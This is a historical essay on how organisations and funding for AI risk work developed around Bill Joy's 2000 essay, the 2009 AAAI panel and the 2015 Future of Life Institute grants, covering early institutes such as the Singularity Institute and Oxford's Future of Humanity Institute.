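# Organisations and money for AI risk work in 2000, 2009 and 2014–2015

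## Three rounds of attention and the question they raise

AI risk work is paid research, policy analysis or outreach aimed at preventing very large harms from advanced artificial intelligence. Very few people did it for a living before 2015, although prominent computer scientists had discussed the dangers before a wide audience in 2000 and 2009. A third round of attention in 2014 and 2015 was followed by funding, a grant competition and new university centres, and the field's growth has lasted.

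In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in a Wired essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species (Joy 2000). Karin (2000) wrote that July that the essay was getting "a lot of buzz", and Joy had repeated the warning at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN. In 2008–2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of their field. AAAI's page about the panel lists New York Times coverage. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, the entrepreneur Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit less than a year old.

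The amount of funded work rose and stayed up only after the third of these occasions. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Two organisations did almost all the work in 2014; by 2016 more than 50 had explicit programmes. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the Puerto Rico conference a landmark and lists research centres that opened later, among them the Centre for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points newcomers to seven research organisations and four grant-makers, one of them a British government institute. The AAAI panel had a successor, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, but it came five years later. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the study's roots to the panel.

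### The hypothesis

One explanation for the difference is that, given comparable warnings, whether attention leads to lasting work depends on whether organisations, funders and academic homes already exist to use it. On this view, Joy's readers in 2000 may have been as worried as the scientists who went to Puerto Rico, but they had almost nowhere to apply for a job or donate money.

The idea has a long history in the sociology of protest. McCarthy and Zald (1973), in *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, objected to theories that explained movements by their members' grievances. They stressed outside resources such as foundations, paid staff and careers in activism, though they thought neither approach adequate by itself. Scott Frickel and Neil Gross applied a similar argument to science in 2005, and people in the small AI risk field knew of it. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel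 on intellectual movements*, summarised their propositions in an interview that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published six months before Puerto Rico. They held that a scientific movement is more likely to succeed when it has access to funding, jobs and prestige, and when its members have places to stay in contact with possible recruits. Frickel added that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient". But the same list includes complaints from high-status insiders and a framing that suits the concerns of people in the field. Neither is a matter of budgets or staff, so a sociologist of science could accept the whole theory and still doubt that institutions made the difference in 2015.

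If the hypothesis is right, several things should show up in the record:

- The organisations, staff and funders in place just before the 2014–2015 attention should clearly outnumber those in place before Joy's essay and before the AAAI panel.
- There should be a traceable route from those earlier organisations to the new work. Their people should have arranged the meetings, written the research agendas, advised the donors or hired the newcomers.
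- The earlier rounds should have left signs of waste, such as scientists who wanted to follow up and found no grant to apply for, or donors who found no suitable recipient.

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be capacity that appeared only after the attention. This is worth looking for because attention often creates institutions. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, observed that public interest in a problem flares up and fades, but the agencies and programmes set up during the flare almost always outlive it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested a version of this against 2,071 changes in the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. Organisational activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. In the policy areas where they could compare before and after, activity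 was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. The finding transfers only loosely to AI risk, because a government can set up an agency by passing a law and a few computer scientists cannot. It does mean that a count of organisations in 2016 is no evidence for the hypothesis. Only capacity that existed before the attention can have helped to use it, and FLI, founded in 2014, is hard to classify as before or after.

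Unused capacity would also be a problem for the hypothesis. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, dated from 2000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, so some capacity already existed in 2009. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these organisations were too small, or had too little standing among AI researchers. That may be true, but the reply risks being circular: if "enough capacity" just means whatever amount was present when a field took off, no case could refute the claim. Measuring capacity by staff, budgets, university posts and grant channels, before looking at what happened next, would avoid this problem.

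The comparison also assumes that the warnings were comparable, and they may not have been. Joy wrote about intelligent machines as one of three technologies. The AAAI panel hardly warned at all. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control, and the relevant subgroup wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. AI itself had also changed by 2015. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman attributed the shift in researchers' mood chiefly to machine perception, which was finally starting to work. With only three cases and this many differences between them, a comparison can make the institutional explanation more or less plausible, but it cannot isolate the effect of institutions as an experiment would.

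Other fields offer no firm expectation either way. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at bioethics, cryonics, the conservative legal movement and several others. He concluded that the obvious methods of building a field (workshops, fellowships, professorships, centres) often work, but found that fields differ hugely in how much of their growth comes from deliberate building rather than outside events.

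### What "capacity" means

Institutional capacity means the organisations, staff, legal and university homes, and grant channels that can turn attention or money into work. It is the easiest of the relevant quantities to observe, because most of it is recorded in payrolls or tax returns.

Absorptive capacity is the rate at which existing people and organisations can turn additional money or interest into useful work. An institute with two researchers and no administrator has some institutional capacity, but it might leave a sudden gift of $5 million unspent for years.

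The term is best known from the study of firms. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know. They drew partly on psychology, including an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was the first language. It follows that a firm's research spending both produces new knowledge and keeps its staff able to understand what others discover.

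Two further steps in Cohen and Levinthal's argument matter for the history of a research field. Capacity is cumulative, because knowledge gained in one period makes learning easier in the next. It also shapes expectations, because people with some expertise can judge whether an early sign is important. Together, these can produce what they called "lockout". A firm that neglects a fast-moving area does not see the significance of new developments there, so it has no reason to invest, and catching up later costs more. Hiring new technical staff does not solve the problem quickly, since they take considerable time to learn a firm's particular needs and routines.

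Cohen and Levinthal were concerned with how firms absorb information and profit from it. In AI risk work, a whole field has to absorb money and interest and turn them into research or policy advice. That is closer to an older usage in development economics. Adler (1965), in *Absorptive Capacity*, recorded that the phrase referred to the amount of capital or foreign aid that a developing country could use productively, and complained that it meant different things to different people. *Aid absorption* more recently defines it as the ability to use extra aid without marked inefficiency or harmful side effects, and cites concerns that Haiti could effectively spend only a fraction of what it received after the 2010 earthquake. Charity evaluators ask much the same question about a single organisation when they estimate its "room for more funding", the extra money it could use well now.

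The role of prior knowledge does carry over from the theory of the firm. By analogy with lockout, if nobody in a discipline has studied a danger, the discipline may also have nobody who can tell a serious warning from a silly one. This is a conjecture about AI research before 2015, and Cohen and Levinthal's work on firms does not establish it.

Latent capacity consists of researchers in ordinary university departments who are not yet working on AI risk but could if someone funded and persuaded them. Computer science departments existed in 2000, 2009 and 2015. If their members could have switched to AI risk easily, specialist institutes would matter much less, and a rich donor inviting grant applications might have been enough at any of those times.

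The best figures on how easily scientists switch topics come from medicine. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic. Winners moved towards the topic, but the effect faded after four to five years. Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million before agreeing to a 30 percent change in direction. Closeness to existing work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity to a competition's topic was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. Even so, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that targeted competitions may attract more productive scientists, enough to offset the extra cost.

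FLI's 2015 competition looks surprisingly cheap beside those numbers. It drew almost 300 applications, and many of the winning projects cost only about $60,000 a year. Biomedical laboratories cost more to run than theoretical computer science projects, which explains some of the gap. Many computer scientists may also have already been working close to the topic. However, Open Philanthropy, which had contributed to the competition, wrote in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that it had grown more concerned that some proposals nominally addressed safety while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. Such proposals increase the number of applications but add little research.

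### Reading the money

Budgets are the most convenient measure of a field's size, but they are easy to misread because pledges, awards and spending can differ in amount and occur years apart. A pledge is money a donor promises, an award is money a funder allocates to named recipients, and spending is money people use for work in a given year.

In an invented example, a donor pledges $1 million to a charity for AI risk research in November of year 1 and pays it all by the end of the year. The next spring, the charity awards $900,000 of it to a university institute, in three yearly payments of $300,000, and has not yet allocated the rest. The institute needs several months to hire anyone, so its spending lags behind its income.

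| Year | Charity receives | Institute receives | Institute spends on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | – | – |
| 2 | – | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | – | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 4 | – | $300,000 | $350,000 |
| 5 | – | – | $150,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

The charity's tax return for year 1 shows $1 million of income, but nobody did any research with it that year. Tax-year receipts are therefore a poor measure of activity in that year. Adding the charity's receipts to the institute's gives $1.9 million, although the work cost $900,000. This double counting comes with regranting, the practice of passing a donor's money on through an intermediary. Now suppose the institute has a total budget of $2 million in year 3, most of it for research on pandemics and nuclear war. Its AI risk spending from this grant is $300,000, or 15 percent of the budget, so counting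 the whole $2 million as AI spending would overstate the size of the field several times over.

The same is true of the real sums from 2015. Musk pledged $10 million. Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 of its own, reported that the first competition could use only $6 million of Musk's money, at $2 million a year for three years. Tegmark's *And the winners are* (2015) announced awards of about $7 million in total. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015) lists the same $1,186,000, because Good Ventures, a foundation, was Open Philanthropy's partner. Adding up the three organisations' announcements makes the competition appear to be worth about $9.4 million.

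Spending came later still. AI Impacts tried to count money when the work took place, and assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent of their grants in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest afterwards. On the full $7 million, that gives about $2.6 million for 2016. The percentages rest on aggregate data and will be wrong for individual grants. For organisations that worked only partly on AI, the estimate uses the share of their projects on the subject. Its figures for companies are rougher and assume $300,000 per researcher per year. The totals for 2014 to 2016 are good enough to show a steep rise, but too coarse for close comparisons between institutes.

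## 2000: Bill Joy's essay and the organisations that existed

In early 2000 there was almost no spending on AI risk work. Joy's essay was the cover story of the April issue of Wired, which went on sale on 13 March. The Singularity Institute did not open until July, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did not yet exist.

Joy's essay received much of its attention because of his standing. Markoff (2000) reported in the New York Times that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy, by contrast, had written an early version of the Unix operating system and co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology.

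### The warning

Joy traced his worry to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil, who expected humans to become robots or merge with them, gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage troubled Joy most. It described a society in which people leave more and more decisions to machines because the results are better. Eventually the decisions become too complex for humans to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. The passage came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought his reasoning was worth answering.

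Joy began his own argument by comparing genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics with the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear bomb took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to need large-scale programmes. The new technologies would require little beyond knowledge, so a small group could cause a catastrophe through malice or by mistake. Their products could also copy themselves, so an engineered virus or a microscopic replicating machine could spread from a single release, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Since companies were developing all three technologies for profit, governments could not confine the work to national laboratories as they had with the bomb.

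Joy's argument about robotics depended on a forecast about hardware. He had expected the steady improvement of computer chips to stall around 2010, until advances in molecular electronics suggested that it could continue for another 30 years. At that rate, computers in 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which Joy thought would be enough for an intelligent robot. Robots that made evolved copies of themselves would soon follow. Joy illustrated the consequences with an analogy from the roboticist Hans Moravec. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems displaced almost all the southern marsupials. In an entirely free market, robots would likewise displace humans by driving up the price of energy and space until humans could not afford to live.

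Joy's account of the danger from AI was thin. He moved from processing power to intelligence while barely discussing software, and admitted that when designing software he had always felt a thinking machine was very far off. The essay's only material on making such a machine safe is Moravec's suggestion of laws requiring robots to be "nice" and a footnote on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The essay could thoroughly frighten computer scientists, but it gave them no technical problem to work on.

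### What a donor could have paid for

Joy considered and rejected technical defences, the kind of answer that engineers most easily turn into projects. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had brought nanotechnology to the public, had proposed a sort of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanoscale machines. Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself. He also thought that shields against robots or engineered organisms would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against.

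Joy saw "relinquishment" as the remaining option, meaning a decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies or to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. To enforce relinquishment, he wanted a system for verifying compliance and a code of conduct for scientists, modelled on the Hippocratic oath, that would oblige them to blow the whistle if necessary.

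A foundation could have funded several of the supporting measures, though not relinquishment itself or a sense of personal responsibility. Verification was hard because inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from legitimate research, in commercial laboratories and partly online, without exposing trade secrets. Arms-control specialists had already worked on a version of this problem for biological weapons. A foundation could have paid them to extend that work, or paid someone to draft the code.

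It could also have paid for meetings, which Joy had been asking for since before the essay came out. *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000) prints a short talk from October 1999 in which Joy, a new member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, told the Academy that bodies like it could bring people together to discuss the future. In the Wired essay, Joy went further and proposed that the Academy take up the subject as an extension of its work with the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings on arms control.

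The lack of a research programme therefore explains less than it first seems to, because a donor could still have supported policy work. It would have kept the money away from AI research, though, since everything on Joy's list was policy work and inspection is much easier to imagine for pathogens than for software.

Some of the essay's vagueness was deliberate. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss (2003) pointed out that the essay did not cover what needed to be done, and Joy answered that including solutions would have made it less striking. After the essay, a short list of suggestions had appeared in the Washington Post, and Joy wished it had received more attention.

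In *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), Walker asked whether a political movement could restrain technological development. Joy replied that society lacked the institutional mechanisms and would need to develop new ones. He meant ways for a whole society to decide which technologies it wants. People can set up something as small as a research institute or a grant programme without any such agreement, so his reply is not clear support for the institutional explanation.

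### Where a persuaded reader could have gone

The closest match was the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had started in the late 1980s to prepare society for advanced technologies, especially nanotechnology. Joy had spoken at its first nanotechnology conference in 1989. By 2000 Foresight had a proposed ethical guideline under which nanotechnologists would not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. A reader who donated to Foresight would have supported an organisation that already had a policy relevant to runaway nanotechnology, but the money would have gone mainly to work on subjects other than AI.

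Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities, took intelligent machines more seriously than almost anyone else at the time. The Extropians argued about them on a mailing list, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. These groups would have been a poor fit for someone who wanted whole fields of research abandoned. Much of what enthusiasts offered newcomers was discussion. A comment under Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* reproduced literature for "Singularity watchers", with events and news lists about "the coming inevitable transition".

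Pugwash had standing with governments and eminent scientists, which the futurists lacked. It had met since 1957, mainly to discuss nuclear weapons. Joy admired its work but regretted that it had begun about 15 years too late. But Pugwash's experience was with weapons that a few states built and controlled, while Joy was afraid of companies and individuals.

One smaller possibility was the Long Now Foundation, which encouraged long-term thinking and was building a clock to last 10,000 years. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, a friend whom Joy had consulted about the essay's ideas, had started it. Another possibility was the Institute for Social Invention in London. Joy had called for a scientists' oath, and the Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* responded that the institute had already proposed one.

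Judging how large a gift any of these groups could have used would require their accounts and staff lists for 2000. None of them worked mainly on the dangers of AI. The first organisation focused on advanced AI was the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded on 27 July 2000. It would also have been a strange choice for a reader convinced by Joy, because it originally aimed to build a self-improving AI and turned to the risks only later.

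### The replies

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford on whether robots would replace humanity by 2100. Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec all spoke, and The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* also lists the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. According to Slashdot, the speakers disagreed about the dates and the degree of danger, but none of them thought intelligent machines were impossible. Hofstadter conceded that this was partly because the panel included no serious doubters, so the speakers' agreement is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

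*Valley to Bill Joy* (Chaudhry, 2000) described Silicon Valley as unimpressed and quoted Joy as saying there had been no "broad outpouring of concern within the industry". Joy thought ordinary people got the point more readily. The technologists who responded had different reasons for doing nothing. Moravec accepted the forecast and welcomed it, calling the transformation of humans into robots "both inevitable and desirable". Merkle considered relinquishment foolish because other countries might go ahead. Koza saw the debate as an old one that scientists had already had in the early 1990s. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology.

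The two news stories quote too few people to establish general opinion, but those quoted include people who knew the subject and had heard the argument. They objected to Joy's remedy or to his alarm, and more institutes and grants might not have changed their minds. Karin, the director of a supercomputing partnership, came closer to what Joy wanted. Karin rejected most of his analysis but called the discussion invaluable, and urged colleagues to join it and to consider nearer problems as well, such as whether to implant tracking chips in small children.

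Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) was the most constructive reply to Joy. In public debates Kurzweil often ended up defending Joy against people who dismissed his scenarios as impossible, so the two differed mainly over what to do. Kurzweil argued that nobody could halt nanotechnology as a field, because it resulted from miniaturisation in countless separate projects. He thought a ban would push the work underground, where the least responsible people would control it, and would deprive patients of treatments they were waiting for.

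The alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous designs and keeping the rest of the field. One example was Foresight's guideline. Another was a scheme by Merkle in which a replicating machine carries no copy of its own instructions and must get them from a secure central server. A donor could have funded work on these engineering proposals, but both were about nanotechnology. Kurzweil asked whether anyone could count on intelligent robots to remain friendly, but suggested no particular safeguard for them.

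Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accused Joy of tunnel vision. They argued that forecasts based on technology alone leave out the laws, markets, protests and habits that change its course. In 1940 a physicist promised households their own uranium power supply. In 1974 nuclear experts expected some 4,000 American reactors by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running by then. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until regulators, consumers and farmers turned against it. Brown and Duguid also thought that Joy's remedies, such as individual scientists refusing to take part, were weak compared with the size of the threat, and that transformative technologies might call for new institutions.

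Brown and Duguid's examples show that forecasters often overrate the speed of a technology. The examples are less reassuring about Joy's central case, a replicator that spreads before regulators or protesters can react, although Brown and Duguid replied that such a replicator would still depend on its physical environment. They discussed AI only briefly, mentioning strong artificial intelligence, along with natural language processing, as something forever just around the next corner. Readers who agreed would have seen no urgent need to found an institute to deal with it.

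### Joy after the essay

Joy kept attention on the subject by continuing to speak about it. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, counted at least one article or public talk a week by that October, when the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton was about to host a lecture. The Harvard Crimson had covered a talk in May at which Joy compared a future self-spreading weapon to the "I Love You" computer virus of the day before. Early in 2001, Grace Cathedral in San Francisco held a forum that took the essay as its starting point. *Re: Bill Joy again*, a message on the Extropians' mailing list, lists the forum's sponsors: a programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science on science, ethics and religion, a theological centre in Berkeley, and three Episcopal bodies. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy to speak at Stanford in April* announced another event for April 2001, more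 than a year after the essay was published.

Universities, churches and scientific societies hosted discussions of the warning for a year. Audience members who wanted to do more than listen faced the choices described above.

Joy never published the book that was meant to follow the essay. By late 2003 he had written two manuscripts. The first was a warning that events had made out of date, and the second prescribed remedies. He held the second back because he was dissatisfied with the remedies, telling Reiss that nobody gets two shots at something like this. He had left Sun that September and answered "maybe" when asked about a start-up. He expected no real discussion of the dangers until after a very large accident. In 2005 he became a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins.

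As a co-founder of Sun, Joy was better placed than most to pay for an institute, but neither Dixon nor Reiss mentions any organisation, fellowship or fund that he started to pursue the subject. His obstacle was at least partly intellectual, because although he had thought harder about the warning than anyone else, he had no prescriptions worth publishing, let alone a plan for others to carry out.

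### The nanotechnology money

Nanotechnology, one of Joy's three technologies, was about to receive a great deal of federal money, including money to study its effects on society. The White House's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), a press release of 21 January, proposed $497 million for the 2001 budget year, including $28 million for ethical, legal and social implications together with workforce training. The fuller plan that went to Congress on 7 February, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), reduced the total to $495 million and kept the $28 million. It also put spending under the same heading at $15 million for 2000. Joy's essay could not have prompted these proposals, since it went on sale five weeks after the second one.

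Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, traced the commitment to earlier federal practice, above all the Human Genome Project's decade-old programme on ethical, legal and social implications. They also listed as a precedent the presidential committee that Joy co-chaired, which in 1999 had recommended research on the "socioeconomic impacts" of information technology. If Joy influenced the January budget at all, it was probably as a government adviser. The committee's recommendation was also the closest thing to an opportunity for federal research on the AI part of his warning, though studying socioeconomic impacts is very different from studying machines escaping human control.

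Social research received less money than the budget heading suggests. Bennett and Sarewitz estimated that the National Science Foundation (NSF) committed about $10 million to it over the first four years, even on a broad definition. That was less than 0.4 percent of the roughly $2.7 billion that the government spent on the initiative, whereas similar research in the genome programme was entitled by law to 5 percent of that programme's budget. Roco (2003), in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology*, put the figure at about $30 million a year, but for research with educational as well as societal implications. Education and training presumably account for most of the difference.

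Joy's influence is easier to find in what people discussed once the programme existed. NSF held a two-day workshop on societal implications in September 2000. The resulting book includes a version of Brown and Duguid's reply and a chapter subtitled "Why the Future Needs Us". Its introduction justified social research as a way to "take advantage of this new technology sooner, better, and with greater confidence". Leading nanotechnologists set out to discredit the idea of self-replicating machines. Bennett and Sarewitz thought this effort had kept the idea out of most mainstream accounts of the technology's social implications. They also suggested, while admitting it was speculation, that scientists had to declare self-replication impossible because the alternative was to take relinquishment seriously.

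The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) ordered a research programme on societal concerns and a centre to study them. It also commissioned a one-time study on responsible development, whose possible subjects included self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into natural environments, and defensive technologies. All three appear in both Joy's essay and Drexler's earlier book. Bennett and Sarewitz, who talked to the staff who drafted the bill, interpreted its societal provisions as a response to a public debate that had begun at about the time of the essay. Press mentions of nanotechnology rose from 183 in 1999 to 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They gave Joy's essay perhaps as much credit for the rise as they gave the federal initiative, but the two came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

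People who had been in the argument from the start had some influence on the law. Before the Act passed, the House science committee held a hearing on the societal implications of nanotechnology, and its witnesses included Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil told the committee that the coming era of nanotechnology would also bring computers with more capacity than the human brain. Local interests also played a part. Senate committee staff pushed for a national centre because they thought the University of South Carolina, in their senior Democrat's home state, could win it.

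The Act came to mention AI by the same sort of accident. The concerns that the programme had to consider included the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". According to Bennett and Sarewitz, this provision reflected the worries of a single representative. Congress usually passes science bills by unanimous consent, so one unhappy member can hold up a bill, and drafters have good reason to accommodate every member.

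In August 2004 NSF opened a competition for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society, worth about $2.6 million a year for five years. Its call for proposals mentioned AI as one possible ethical topic in a long list that included barriers to commercial adoption and worker training. In 2005 NSF chose to fund two centres, at the University of California, Santa Barbara and at Arizona State University, where Bennett and Sarewitz worked.

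Scholars of science and society almost entirely ignored nanotechnology during the 1990s, and Bennett and Sarewitz found that these scholars began studying it only when federal grants appeared in about 2001. No comparable grant programme existed for work on the dangers of AI, which were only mentioned in the rules for nanotechnology funding.

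## The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute in the 2000s

The Singularity Institute, a charity based at first in Georgia, and FHI at Oxford worked on the dangers of advanced AI in the decade after Joy's essay. FHI also studied other threats to humanity's future, and much of its early work was on the ethics of human enhancement. Each had a wealthy backer by 2006 but only a handful of paid staff throughout the decade.

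### From building AI to making it safe

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Sabine Atkins and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins, and the Atkinses provided the first money. The "Singularity" is a predicted moment when self-improving machines rapidly overtake human intelligence, and the founders wanted to bring it about. Until 2006, the institute's tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

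The institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, which made donations from Americans tax-deductible. In the announcement, Yudkowsky (2001) listed the institute's subjects as "seed AI", meaning AI that can understand and rewrite itself, and "Friendly AI", meaning goal systems that would make such a machine benevolent. The institute had begun promoting Friendly AI to other AI projects, but its long-term purpose was to design and teach its own seed AI. That July it started work on Flare, a programming language intended for building it, and cancelled the project in 2003.

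From early on, the Singularity Institute planned to make safety a feature of the machine it hoped to build. It turned only slowly towards preventing harm. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality, which made building one look much more dangerous. But the purpose the institute adopted in 2007 was still to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI. That year it appointed Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI, as director of research, and in 2008 it gave initial funding to his OpenCog project. Counting the institute's whole budget in those years as AI risk work would overstate how much it spent on that work.

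The early budgets were tiny. Reinhart (2011), a prospective donor with no connection to the institute, examined its filings from 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI – An Examination*. Until 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of a salary. According to the filings, no public funds went into these grants because Yudkowsky was also an officer, which suggests that the money came from insiders such as the Atkinses.

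In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. It found a director, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004. A fundraising drive from July to October 2004 raised $35,000, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute*, and the institute ended the year with about $32,000. In February 2005 it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it soon found a much richer supporter.

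### Thiel's money and the Singularity Summits

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who then ran the investment firm Clarium Capital, offered to match donations to the institute up to $100,000. The campaign ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. Donations reached the limit, so the campaign raised $200,000 including Thiel's match, nearly six times as much as the 2004 drive. The institute planned to spend the money on more full-time staff, another research fellow and a public conference at Stanford. Thiel joined its board of advisers in the last week of the campaign.

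The first Singularity Summit took place on 13 May 2006. Thiel moderated, and about 1,300 people attended. Kurzweil gave the keynote, and Hofstadter and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute also spoke, so the Singularity Institute had brought together several people from the earlier argument over Joy's essay. Bostrom came from Oxford. The Summit became an annual event and was free until 2008, when the Singularity Institute began to charge for tickets and look for sponsors.

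The Summits were good publicity, but they cost a lot for an organisation of this size. The 2007 event cost $101,577, and Thiel's gift that year was $125,000. The institute's later income is also a poor guide to its research because it includes revenue from the Summits. Reinhart found that the event was making a surplus by 2010, but before then it had used up donors' money as well as ticket revenue.

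Most of the institute's income came from a few people. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000 that made up most of the year's donations. Reinhart had expected to find a broad base of small donors and wrote of having been "out to lunch" when making that prediction. In a February 2011 interview, the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000–700,000 they had received over the past year. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists the Thiel Foundation among the ten donors who have each given at least $500,000 since 2000.

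The institute had little protection against losing one of these donors. It ran a surplus in every year Reinhart examined except 2008, when it spent part of what it had saved in 2007. Even so, its assets would not have covered a full year's spending.

In 2009 the institute's gross receipts were $631,794, the highest of the decade. In November of that year Amy Willey Labenz, who had started as an intern in September, discovered that a contractor had been stealing from the institute. The institute reported a loss of $118,803, nearly a fifth of the year's receipts, and later recovered some of the money through the courts. In December it made Labenz chief compliance officer, and according to a comment under Reinhart's article, board members later began reviewing transactions at their monthly meetings. The institute's bookkeeping had evidently not kept up with its income, and before the theft it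 had been handling more than half a million dollars a year without anyone checking the accounts closely enough.

*SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala, 2011) compared what the two organisations had produced. The Singularity Institute paid salaries to three people in both 2008 and 2009. It listed 15 papers for the three years, and other authors had cited only one of them, once, though papers that recent had had little time to attract citations. Much of Yudkowsky's time had also gone into "the Sequences", about a million words of blog posts on rationality and AI. In February 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog that had more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. The institute began a visiting fellows programme in 2009, and many of the fellows had first come across the institute through LessWrong.

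### James Martin's gift to Oxford

FHI was founded with a small share of a large gift to Oxford from James Martin, a futurist who had made a fortune in information technology. Martin thought the twenty-first century would be "make or break" for humanity, and in the early 2000s he was preparing to fund research on the future at the university. Nick Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, was interested in what he called existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, and made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner.

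Ough puts Martin's 2005 gift at more than £70 million. The Lifeboat Foundation (2007), which gave Martin an award for the institute's work, put it at $100 million, or roughly £55 million at the time. Either sum was very large for Oxford, but it paid for a new school of research institutes, the James Martin 21st Century School, and FHI's share was enough for a few people for three years. In March 2009 Martin offered the School another $50 million if other donors would match it, and they did.

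Personal contact seems to have mattered a great deal. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's first researchers, writes in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the most surprising thing about FHI is that it ever started. Academic funders like topics with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline, and FHI had none of these. Martin continued to support the institute in person when he visited Oxford. A less sympathetic donor could have given Oxford the same amount with none of it going to existential risk.

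FHI's finances are harder to follow than an American charity's, because an institute inside a British university does not have to publish tax filings. The best figures come from FHI's own reports, which readers quoted in the comments under Sotala's article. In the year to September 2009, about half the budget came from the School and about half from private donors. The donations totalled roughly £231,000, including £161,308 from one unnamed philanthropist. If the two halves were equal, the whole budget was about £462,000, or $711,000 at the time, and that donor supplied about 35 percent of it. FHI was therefore nearly as exposed to the loss of a supporter as the Singularity Institute was.

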